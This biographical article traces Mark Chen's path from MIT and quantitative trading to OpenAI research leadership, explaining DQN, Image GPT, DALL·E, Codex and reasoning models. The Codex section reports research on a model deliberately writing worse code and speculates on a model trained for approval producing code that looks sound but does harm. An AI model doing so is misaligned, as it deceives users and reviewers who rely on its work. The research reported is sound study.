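# Mark Chen: from MIT and quantitative trading to chief research officer of OpenAI

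## Mathematics at MIT, trading, and the move to OpenAI in 2018

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He shares control of its research with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Chen's appointment in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), and Chen still held the post in September 2026, when *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an interview with him about the company's safety record. Only a few companies build AI systems as advanced as OpenAI's, so the people who choose their research projects have unusual influence over what the technology becomes. Chen took the job without a doctorate, after about six years in finance and several more leading work on models that produce images and code.

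Neural networks and language models recur throughout his career. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training consists of feeding the network examples, measuring its error on each, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. After "the capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. A network that predicts well enough across a large part of the internet can also write, answer questions and program.

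In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, such as points in a game, rather than by copying correct answers. It acts, then adjusts its weights so that it more often makes the choices that led to reward. Both kinds of training use compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Compute is expensive and every research team wants more of it, so allocating it takes up a good part of Chen's present job.

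### MIT and the programming contests

Chen graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 with a bachelor's degree in mathematics with computer science, according to a speaker biography that MIT Technology Review published while he was OpenAI's head of frontiers research. OECD's *Mark Chen*, a 2023 conference biography, describes the degree in the same words. Both texts probably came from OpenAI, so they amount to one source. Two online profiles, IQ.wiki's *Mark Chen* and NeuronFeed's *Mark Chen*, instead list a first degree from Caltech and a doctorate from New York University. Chen has contradicted both claims, saying that he went to college at MIT and came to OpenAI without a doctorate in the field.

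In *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, from a podcast by the chip designer Arm, Chen recalled that he had expected to become a mathematician and started programming only towards the end of college, after a roommate goaded him into it. He gave a similar account in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an episode of the Core Memory podcast, where he blamed the delay on "the hubris of a mathematician". His MIT classmates Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano became well known in AI safety research. Chen did computer science class projects with Steinhardt, who now runs the research organisation Transluce, and Christiano later worked at OpenAI.

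After graduating, Chen and his college friends competed in online programming contests every weekend, at first mainly to stay in touch. He was good at it, though by his own estimate never at the very top. He began writing problems for the USA Computing Olympiad, which selects and trains the American team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, and eventually became one of the team's coaches.

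The international olympiad is a contest for school students. Each country sends four, who compete individually on two days, with three problems and five hours each day. A problem describes a situation and asks for a program that computes the right answer for any input within stated limits. Judges run each program under a time limit on test cases that the contestant has not seen, so a correct method that is too slow loses points. Contestants spend more of the five hours finding the method than typing the program. Chen told Arm that good problems don't fit any known set of techniques, because otherwise every contestant would recognise the solution.

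Selection for the American team starts with contests in four divisions, from bronze to platinum. In 2025 the team won one gold medal, two silvers and a bronze, according to USACO's *2025-2026 Finalists Announced*. It is unclear when Chen joined the coaching staff. USACO describes its coaches as volunteers, most of them university students, and its list of coaches at the 2017 training camp includes Steinhardt but not Chen. By 2023 his official biographies mentioned the role. He has said that the students motivate themselves and that coaching is largely about morale, helping them keep a bad hour from ruining the rest of the contest. He sees the same problem in managing researchers, whose bad stretches last months rather than hours.

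### Six years in trading

Chen had planned to go into theoretical computer science. In his final year at MIT, he took an internship on a whim at Jane Street, a trading firm known for hiring mathematicians. He liked that the practical problems there were as interesting as academic ones, and he went into finance.

His official biographies describe him as a quantitative trader who built machine-learning algorithms for equities (shares in companies) and futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). Models of this kind use recent prices, trading volumes and other data to estimate where a price will go next, sometimes only fractions of a second ahead. Automated rules then turn the estimate into orders. Chen has said that the work taught him rigour in experiments, since a trader can't fudge the benchmark, which is whether the model makes money. He also told Arm that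 in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react first, speed and private sources of data matter so much that modelling is only part of a firm's advantage.

Accounts of where he did this work don't agree. His official biography refers to "several proprietary trading firms", meaning firms that trade with their own money, and names only Jane Street. Later profiles often omit the others. Gold House's *Mark Chen*, for instance, describes him as a quantitative trader at Jane Street and mentions no other employer. Chen told Arm that Jane Street was an internship, and that he then spent a couple of years at a hedge fund and a couple more as a partner at a high-frequency trading firm, neither of which he named. A machine-compiled profile on me.sh lists Integral Technology and Tech Square Trading as employers and also treats Jane Street as an internship. It is a weak source, but it fits Chen's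 account. The most plausible explanation is that profile writers took the one famous name from the official biography and presented it as his whole trading career.

The exact length of Chen's trading career is unclear. He graduated in 2012 and joined OpenAI in 2018, which leaves six years. Speaking to Arm, he agreed that it lasted "about five or six years". On the Core Memory podcast, he described waking up "after four or five years" to find himself competing against the same firms. The two remarks can both be right, since the second is about when he became disillusioned, not necessarily when he left.

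Chen has given two main reasons for leaving trading. The first was its culture. Traders are valued for what they know, so their first instinct is to hide a discovery from as many people as possible, and Chen found that this bred rivalry and mistrust even among colleagues at the same firm. The second was that the work seemed to change nothing outside the industry. The same competitors got a little faster every year, and their breakthroughs made no difference to anyone else. He told Arm that he joined a nonprofit partly in reaction against a materialistic world.

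This account comes entirely from interviews Chen gave in 2025 as a senior executive at OpenAI. A story about giving up money for more meaningful work suits that position, but his specific complaints are still believable because trading firms do depend on secrecy.

### AlphaGo and the Atari network

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Chen did not play Go and, as he admitted in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, had not been reading AI research. But he thought the program had done something creative, and he wanted to understand how. In his spare time after work, he set out to reproduce an earlier DeepMind result, the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen.

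The Q in the name stands for a quantity that would make any game easy. For a given screen and a given joystick action, Q is the total reward a player can expect from that point on if it takes the action and then plays as well as possible, with distant points counting for a little less than immediate ones. A player who knew Q exactly would never need to plan. It would simply choose the action with the highest value every time. DQN is a neural network that learns to estimate Q by playing, in a loop:

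1. The network takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs one number for each possible action, its current estimate of Q.
2. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Some of the time it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying things it would otherwise never discover. Early in training almost every action is random.
3. It stores the experience in a memory: the frames before, the action, the points gained and the frames after.
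4. It draws a small random batch of stored experiences and works out, for each, what the estimate should have been.
5. It adjusts the weights to bring its estimates closer to those targets, and goes back to the game.

The fourth step contains the main idea. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next screen, $a'$ runs over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below one, typically 0.99. Suppose an action earned 1 point and the network's best estimate for the next screen is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5 for that action, training pushes the figure up.

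The network trains on targets that come partly from its own estimates, which are worthless at the start, but the points scored in the game provide real information. The network first learns the value of the moment just before a point, then of the moment before that, and so on back through the game. DeepMind added two devices to keep the process stable. The network trains on random draws from memory, which prevents it from training on a long run of nearly identical frames. An older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only at intervals, supplies the estimates used in the targets, so the targets do not change with every adjustment.

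Chen remembers DQN as playing many Atari games at an effectively superhuman level, which was true of some games. In DeepMind's 2015 results, the system reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before earning any.

The project suited someone with a day job. DeepMind had published the method along with its settings, Atari emulators were free, and one good graphics card could train the network on a game in days. Chen could also tell from the game score whether his copy worked, much as a trader can judge a model by its profit. He now recommends the same route to people who find AI intimidating. He considers the field "very shallow" next to theoretical physics or mathematics, and thinks three to six months on a project such as DQN can bring a newcomer close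 to the frontier. His own case supports that advice, but may overstate how easy the route is, because he had a mathematics degree and years of experience building predictive models for a living. By 2017 or 2018 he was also looking into neural networks for trading, when finance firms were setting up their first clusters of machines to train them.

### OpenAI in 2018

Chen told Arm that he started at OpenAI as a "resident", a position for people without a doctorate in the field, and that Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, took a chance on him and trained him in machine learning. The term "resident" is probably a later one, since OpenAI says its residency programme dates from 2022, when it merged two older schemes, Fellows and Scholars.

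The Fellows program closely matches his description. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) invited applications from people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the subject. It offered up to six places from September, paid at the level of a selective software internship. Fellows would spend two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the project under a mentor. Applicants had to show past projects or serious self-study, and a working copy of DQN would have met that requirement. Chen is not among the six summer Fellows OpenAI named that year, so he more likely belonged to the autumn class. OpenAI (2019) reported hiring all six members of that class and mentioned mathematics among their previous fields. Chen's membership in it is an inference from the dates and his own description.

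Either way, he began as a trainee, so SiliconANGLE (2025) is wrong that he had been head of frontier research since 2018. The outlet seems to have combined a later title with the year he arrived.

Chen's memory of the company's size is also doubtful. When the Core Memory host suggested that OpenAI had about 50 people in 2018, Chen answered that it was "much closer to 20". But *The OpenAI Coder Who Spun Tech On its Head*, Victor's profile of OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, puts the organisation at around 50 people in 2017, and it seems unlikely to have shrunk by more than half while taking on six trainees at a time. Chen may have been thinking of the researchers he worked with. Brad Lightcap, who joined as chief financial officer in 2018, also remembered a small, "sleepy nonprofit", as Fortune (2025) reported.

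Games were still a large part of the research. In May 2018 OpenAI released the full version of Gym Retro, a tool for reinforcement learning, which increased the number of video games it offered from about 100 to more than 1,000. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (2018), a news digest with the same title as the call for Fellows, lists that release beside an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest experiments would soon need far more compute than a trader working at home in the evenings would have.

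Chen told Arm that he was "somewhat of a skeptic" when he joined OpenAI about artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's that the lab had set out to build. He changed his mind as he watched the models improve.

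## Research at OpenAI: images, code and vision

Chen's reputation as a researcher comes from his work from 2020 to 2023 on Image GPT, the DALL·E image generators, the code-writing model Codex, and the part of GPT-4 that handles pictures. MIT Technology Review put him on its 2025 Innovators Under 35 list for this work, when he was 34, and wrote that he had "spearheaded Codex" and led a team that pioneered ways of feeding images to AI models.

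Phrases like these can cover different kinds of credit. By convention in machine learning, the first author of a paper did most of the hands-on work, and asterisks mark people who contributed equally. A team leader has a management role, choosing people and research directions and finding the compute, and may appear anywhere in the author list, often last. "Spearheaded" is a journalist's word with no agreed meaning, and it could describe either role. Chen was first author of the Image GPT and Codex papers. He was a team leader on DALL·E 2 and GPT-4's vision, but it is doubtful that he was one on the original DALL·E.

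### Image GPT

In pre-training, a network first learns to predict large amounts of raw data and then needs few labelled examples to learn a particular task. By 2020 this had proved valuable for language models, but computer vision still relied mostly on images that people had labelled by hand. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) applied the method to images with as few changes as possible, even reusing the code of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

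GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. An image also has to be turned into a sequence, which can be very long. A typical photo for image recognition is 224 pixels square, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A transformer compares the positions in its sequence with one another, so the memory for those comparisons grows with the square of the length. The comparisons would take roughly 20,000 times as much memory for the photo as for a text of about a thousand tokens.

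The team shortened the sequence in two steps. They first shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which left 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. They then grouped similar colours to make a palette of 512, and replaced each pixel's three values with the number of the closest palette colour. This left one token per pixel, or 1,024 tokens.

The network goes through these tokens row by row from the top left and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product of the individual predictions:

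$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the network assigns higher probability to real pictures. The design does not encode that images are two-dimensional, so the network has to learn from the data that a pixel tends to match the one directly above it, which comes 32 places earlier in the sequence.

The aim was image recognition, so the team tested whether predicting pixels had taught the network anything about what the pictures showed. They froze its weights and trained only a simple linear classifier on the internal values it computed for each image, a test called a linear probe. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos in ten categories, Chen and colleagues reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.3% for SimCLR, a leading method that also learned without labels. When they let training adjust the whole network, accuracy rose to 99.0%,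 matching the best model pre-trained on labelled images.

The most useful internal values came from the middle of the network. Using the last layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 percentage points. The paper's tentative explanation is that the early layers gather information about the whole image and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel.

CIFAR-10 made the method look stronger than it was, because its photos are already 32 pixels square and lose nothing in the shrinking. On ImageNet, which has full-size photos in 1,000 categories, the same model scored only 60.3%. A larger model, with 6.8 billion weights and pictures 64 pixels square, reached 72.0% when the team combined values from five layers. SimCLR scored 76.5% with about an eighteenth as many weights. A lower ImageNet figure that is sometimes quoted, 69.0%, comes from an earlier abstract of the paper and refers to a model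 that predicted compressed codes instead of pixels, an approach later used in DALL·E.

Chen is the paper's first and corresponding author, so the OECD biography's statement that he "created Image GPT" is fair shorthand for his role as the main author in a team effort. *Transforming Pixels*, a write-up from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise referred to "OpenAI researchers led by Mark Chen". But MIT Technology Review overstates his contribution when it writes that he "figured out how to adapt the transformer architecture" to images. His paper cites image-generating transformers from 2018 and 2019, the later one by a team that included his co-author Rewon Child. Image GPT contributed evidence that pixel prediction, with enough compute, produces a network that is good at recognition.

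Later in 2020, a Google team fed a transformer patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of single pixels, which turns a 224-by-224-pixel photo into 196 tokens. Patches became the usual choice of token for image recognition.

### DALL·E and DALL·E 2

DALL·E makes pictures from written descriptions. Earlier systems had trained on fairly small sets of captioned images, and Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues suspected that this limited their performance (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). The researchers collected 250 million image-caption pairs from the internet and used them to train a transformer with 12 billion weights.

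Raw pixels at the resolution the team wanted, 256 by 256, would have taken too much memory and wasted much of the network's capacity on fine texture rather than the larger shapes that make an object recognisable. They therefore trained a separate network to compress each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes, and to rebuild the image from the grid. This reduces 196,608 colour values to 1,024 tokens, a factor of 192, but loses some detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the lettering on a shopfront.

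The caption takes up to 256 tokens and is followed by 1,024 image tokens, for a single sequence of up to 1,280. As in Image GPT, the transformer learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, but the sequence now begins with words. Chen described the general idea to MIT Technology Review as a representation that "treats images like a strange language". To make a new picture, the transformer receives a caption and generates image tokens, which the compression network turns back into pixels.

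The team selected the published results by generating 512 images for each caption and ranking them with CLIP, another OpenAI network, which scores how well an image fits a text. Groups of five people then voted between the selected images and those from DF-GAN, one of the best earlier systems. DALL·E's image won the vote for realism 90.0% of the time and the vote for matching the caption 93.3% of the time. But on a specialised collection of bird photographs, DALL·E trailed the best earlier system by nearly 40 points on a standard measure of image quality. It was also unreliable at attaching properties to the right object. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals.

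Chen's role in the first DALL·E is the most doubtful of his credits. Aditya Ramesh is the paper's first author and its contact, and Chen is seventh of eight authors. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the announcement of 5 January that year, lists Ramesh, Mikhail Pavlov, Gabriel Goh and Scott Gray as primary authors and Chen among the supporting authors. Yet the speaker biography on MIT Technology Review's events site says he led "the team that created DALL·E". The OECD biography, from March 2023, says he led the team behind DALL·E 2 and makes no such claim about the first version, which fits the evidence better. Chen may have managed some of the people involved, but neither the paper nor the announcement shows it.

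DALL·E 2, from April 2022, worked differently. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, gave up the single sequence of tokens and built on CLIP, which turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its subject and style. They divided the work between two networks. The prior takes a caption and predicts the embedding of a suitable image. The decoder then produces an image to fit that embedding by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. In symbols, with $y$ the caption, $z$ the embedding and $x$ the image:

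$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\, P(z \mid y)$$

The first factor is the decoder and the second is the prior. The decoder produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more networks enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, the team called the design unCLIP because it makes images from embeddings, the reverse of what CLIP does.

Researchers usually evaluated image generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so lower scores are better. DALL·E 2 scored 10.39 and the original DALL·E about 28. In comparisons with GLIDE, a diffusion model OpenAI had published a few months earlier, people judged DALL·E 2's images more varied 70.5% of the time but more realistic only 48.9% of the time. DALL·E 2 was worse than GLIDE at prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube",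 because CLIP's embedding does not clearly record which colour belongs to which object. It also struggled to spell words on signs.

The paper lists Chen last and marks the other four authors, but not him, as equal contributors. Last place often goes to the senior person who oversaw the work, so the byline is consistent with the claim that he led the DALL·E 2 team while others did most of the research.

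OpenAI has since retired the DALL·E line. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the date for removing DALL·E 2 and 3 from its developer service, and Notebookcheck reported that DALL·E would disappear from ChatGPT on 30 August. In November 2026 OpenAI was directing developers to two image models in its gpt-image-2.6 series.

### Codex

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write simple programs from a description even though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested how far deliberate training could improve that ability. In May 2020 they gathered Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They removed some files, including those that were probably machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes. They then further trained GPT models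 with up to 12 billion weights on this code. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English text did not improve the final result, though it made training faster.

Chen's team tested Codex by running the programs it wrote. Researchers had often scored generated code by its similarity to a reference answer, but a program can resemble the reference and still behave differently, or do the same thing with different code. The team's test, HumanEval, consists of 164 problems, each with a description of a Python function and an average of 7.7 automatic checks. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the checks for its problem, much as in the programming contests Chen coached for. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones, and Codex might have seen them in training.

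A language model can give a different answer each time, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts and checking for a success would give a noisy estimate. The team generated a larger number $n$ for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct program:

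$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them work, and we want to estimate its chance of solving the problem within 2 attempts. There are $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ ways to choose two programs, and $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, but Chen and his coauthors show that it is biased. They used 200 programs per problem and averaged the result over all 164 problems.

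| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models of similar size | about 0% | about 0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion weights | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-J was a freely available model whose training data included some code. Codex-S had extra training on standalone functions from contest websites and open-source projects. The paper's abstract gives 70.2% instead of 72.3% for Codex with 100 attempts.

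The results in the right-hand column are more striking, but they depend on having a way to pick out the working program, and a programmer waiting for a suggestion usually has no ready-made tests. When the team had Codex-S write 100 programs for each problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5% of the problems. Codex solved almost none of the harder problems. On the competition-level part of APPS, another set of programming problems, it solved 0.02% with one attempt and 3.23% with a thousand. Codex also did worse with longer instructions. The team made artificial tasks by chaining simple operations on a piece of text, and each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three.

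The Codex paper lists Chen first among 58 authors and marks him as an equal contributor with Jerry Tworek, Heewoo Jun, Qiming Yuan, Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto and Jared Kaplan. According to both official biographies, he also led the development of Codex. It is therefore reasonable to say he "spearheaded" the work, as long as the other five are also credited.

The OECD biography describes Codex as the system that powers GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. According to the paper, Copilot ran on "a distinct production version" of Codex, so the published scores are for the research models, not the product.

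### What the Codex paper said about risk

Chen and his colleagues gave several pages to possible harms. The most immediate was that programmers would rely on Codex too much. It could suggest code that looked right but wasn't, and beginners would be the least likely to notice. It could also write insecure code. They judged that Codex did not yet make malicious software much easier to write, but expected that stronger models would. They thought the effect on programmers' jobs might be limited at first, since engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding.

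"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" defines a system as misaligned if it can do what the user wants but "chooses" not to, and as incompetent if it lacks the ability. Chen and his colleagues tested for misalignment by giving Codex prompts that contained code with subtle bugs. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after clean examples, which showed that it was able to do better. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not close the gap, which was wider in larger models.

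Codex could do this without any intention, because it had learned to continue files as their authors would have, and a file with bugs tends to have more further down. The experiment still showed that making a model bigger would not by itself make it more helpful, and could make this problem worse. The paper also raised a more speculative concern, that a much more capable model trained to win users' approval might write code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something harmful.

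"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" showed less concern about copyright. It cited an earlier argument that training on public data is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and a study that found fewer than 0.1% of Codex's outputs matched code from its training data. But in 2025 MIT Technology Review listed lawsuits over training data among the problems Chen would have to deal with.

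General-purpose models soon overtook Codex. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval with one attempt, more than twice the Codex score. OpenAI still uses the Codex name for a coding product and in model names such as gpt-5.3-codex, which it plans to shut down in April 2027. *CodeEval* (2026), a newer benchmark for code-writing models, scores programs by running test cases, as HumanEval does.

### Vision in GPT-4

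GPT-4 was a multimodal model that accepted text and images in any order and replied in text. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a user asked what was funny about a set of photos of a phone adapter. GPT-4 answered that the joke was the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated monitor connector into a small modern phone.

The report gives little information on how well this worked in general, but it compares GPT-4's exam results with and without vision. The differences were mostly small. Vision raised the score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from 157 to 163 out of 170. On AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, the score rose from 48 to 60 out of 150, but on the easier AMC 10 it fell from 36 to 30. The bar exam score did not change.

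MIT Technology Review wrote that the way Chen's team encoded images continued from Image GPT through the DALL·E series to GPT-5. This claim is hard to check because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. DALL·E 2 had already departed from the team's method, and the GPT-4 report does not reveal whether that model's image input derived from Image GPT.

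The unusually detailed credits for GPT-4 list Chen as one of 14 core contributors to vision and as "Vision team co-lead, Deployment lead". Christine McLeavey is vision team lead, and Jamie Kiros, Daniel Levy, Hyeonwoo Noh and Raul Puri are overall vision co-leads. Noh is also research lead, and Casey Chu led the initial prototype. Chen is listed under deployment and post-training, the work of turning a trained network into something people can use, but not under architecture research. His biographies correctly say that he led the team but omit that he shared the job. A year later, the multimodal lead on GPT-4's successor was Prafulla Dhariwal, a co-author of Image GPT and DALL·E 2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

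## Promotion to chief research officer and what the job involves

Chen took charge of OpenAI's research organisation in September 2024, after Bob McGrew resigned as chief research officer. Chen took that title six months later.

### The titles and the vacancies behind them

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Chen was head of frontiers research. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, he worked on multimodal models and reasoning. The job therefore combined his established work on images with reasoning, a field in which OpenAI had not yet released a product.

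Several leaders above Chen left OpenAI in 2024. On 14 May OpenAI (2024) announced that Ilya Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Pachocki, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and had led the development of GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. On 25 September Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned. Later that day Altman announced that McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research leader, were also leaving, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (2024).

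Altman told staff the same day that Chen would become senior vice president of research and run the research organisation with Pachocki, both of them reporting to Altman. He said Chen had long been the planned successor to McGrew, although the change had come sooner than expected. Altman had an obvious reason to make the loss of three leaders in a day look orderly, but Chen was a plausible successor because he had already led several research teams.

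OpenAI promoted Chen to chief research officer on 24 March 2025 as part of a reorganisation. Altman was turning to the technical side of the company, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took over the business and daily operations. In the public announcement, Altman called Chen's role "expanded", made him responsible for progress in both capability and safety, and asked him to integrate research tightly with product development. Chen had already been running research for six months, so the link to products was probably the main addition. He still held the post at the end of September 2026.

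### Ranking 300 projects

Chen oversees fields including language models, reinforcement learning, multimodal models and alignment, according to Arm. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen said that he and Pachocki review and rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months. They then tell the research staff of about 500 people what the priorities are and allocate compute to match. Chen said the hardest part is telling a team that OpenAI can't support its project for now.

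With 300 projects and 500 people, each project has fewer than two people on average, though the largest training runs must occupy many more. Spending ten minutes on each project would take 50 hours, so Chen and Pachocki presumably know many of them only from summaries by people who want the compute. Chen said researchers get "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing.

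Chen has said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. He gave no figures, and the boundary between the two is unclear, because a large experiment with a new training method may count as exploration even if the method goes straight into the next model.

OpenAI has published one detailed example of compute moving between projects, in *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the compute in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

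*Media Monitor* reported that in September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, Chen said OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety work.

### Sharing the job with Pachocki

MIT Technology Review, which interviewed both men in July 2025, described Pachocki as setting the research roadmap and long-term technical vision, and Chen as building and managing the teams. Chen described his job in similar but broader terms on the Core Memory podcast, saying that he works out the research organisation's priorities and is accountable for execution. He also has a say in the roadmap, since he and Pachocki rank the projects together.

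Chen objects to placing researchers above engineers. He said a lab that does so has "already lost the game", because training a big model depends on many small engineering gains, such as faster low-level code and reliable arithmetic across thousands of chips. He also tolerates different kinds of researcher. Some are good at carrying out a clear plan, while others produce mostly bad ideas and then, just as he begins to doubt them, a superb one.

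Both leaders have to protect long-term research inside a company that sells products. Chen says OpenAI remains a pure research company at its core, and that if it wins at research, the commercial value will be easy to create. He is also wary of racing competitors with each release. He argued that an incremental update might put OpenAI ahead for a few weeks or months, but that finding the next paradigm matters far more.

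In practice, products also shape the research. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chen and Pachocki discussed the launch of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI had been offering one series of models that answered immediately and another that reasoned for a long time, and users had to choose between them. Removing that choice became a research problem because the system had to determine how much reasoning each request needed. OpenAI's coding models had a related fault, spending too long on easy problems and not long enough on the hardest ones.

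OpenAI also has to choose between research goals. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it concentrated on the subject. It has chosen not to, because he considers automated AI research and alignment more urgent.

### The bet on reasoning models

Chen's favourite example of a long-term bet is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. An ordinary language model can do this to some extent, but reinforcement learning makes the model much better at it. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing out its steps each time, and a program checks its final answers against the known one. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model more often produces the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. With enough practice, it learns to notice mistakes, abandon a failing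 approach and try another.

OpenAI was working on reinforcement learning before it had language models. Chen and Pachocki told a16z that the long-standing difficulty was choosing an environment to train in. Games have clear rewards but little connection to the rest of the world. Language models already contained a detailed picture of the world, so the lab tried to make reinforcement learning work on top of them.

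Pachocki says the first results that convinced him came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow. He and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. In late 2025 Chen said that OpenAI had made the bet "more than two years ago", which is consistent with Pachocki's date. Chen remembers the bet as very unpopular, because pre-training and post-training were going well and many people saw no need for a third line of work. His 2023 biography confirms that he was already working on reasoning, but the claim that the bet was unpopular rests on his memory.

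Chen and Pachocki said that software bugs could go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment run in the meantime, and that they had to work through several such problems to develop the first reasoning models.

OpenAI tracked the models' results in programming contests, where it could compare them with its own staff. At first the models performed like an average contestant. Chen recalls walking into a meeting and seeing that they had passed him. Pachocki, the stronger competitor, was "a bit smug" about this until the models passed him too, a month or two later. In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model came second in a contest run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site.

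Those results were also harder to interpret than earlier test scores. The two men explained to a16z that a lab can use reinforcement learning to train a model to be an expert in one chosen field. A high score in that field is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it was when every model went through the same broad pre-training.

### Credit for o1 and o3

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in preview in September 2024, and o3 followed in 2025. NeuronFeed's profile of Chen calls him "an architect" of the o1 models, but it also wrongly credits him with two degrees. MIT Technology Review's July 2025 article linked the breakthrough to Pachocki and Sutskever instead, and Pachocki's account of the decisive night doesn't mention Chen.

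OpenAI's published credits for o1 list Chen and Pachocki among the project's seven leaders. They name Jerry Tworek, Chen's co-author on the Codex paper, as the overall lead. The credits also list more than 20 foundational researchers below the leaders. Wagner noted in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025) that Shengjia Zhao was one of them. "Architect" is therefore too strong if it suggests that Chen designed the method. He helped lead the work and, from September 2024, ran the organisation that turned it into a series of products.

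### The return to pre-training

By 2025 reasoning had become the fashionable part of the field, but Chen and Pachocki put new effort into pre-training. In the Core Memory interview, a few days after Google released Gemini 3 that November, Chen said they had spent the past half year "supercharging" that work. They had assembled a special team and were "building that muscle" at OpenAI. His wording suggests that the lab's pre-training ability had weakened while it concentrated on reasoning.

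Chen said that OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and would release them soon. He had an incentive to say this because Google had just launched Gemini 3. Pachocki gave better evidence the following September, when he wrote that improved pre-training was making models much smarter even when they answered without written reasoning.

The decision reflects a belief in scaling, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train it with more compute. Chen wants algorithms that can use "orders of magnitude" more compute than OpenAI has today. Pachocki goes further and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, which tend to come to those with the most compute. If he is right, exploratory research and large training runs compete less than they appear to in the ranking exercise.

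### Meta's recruiting campaign

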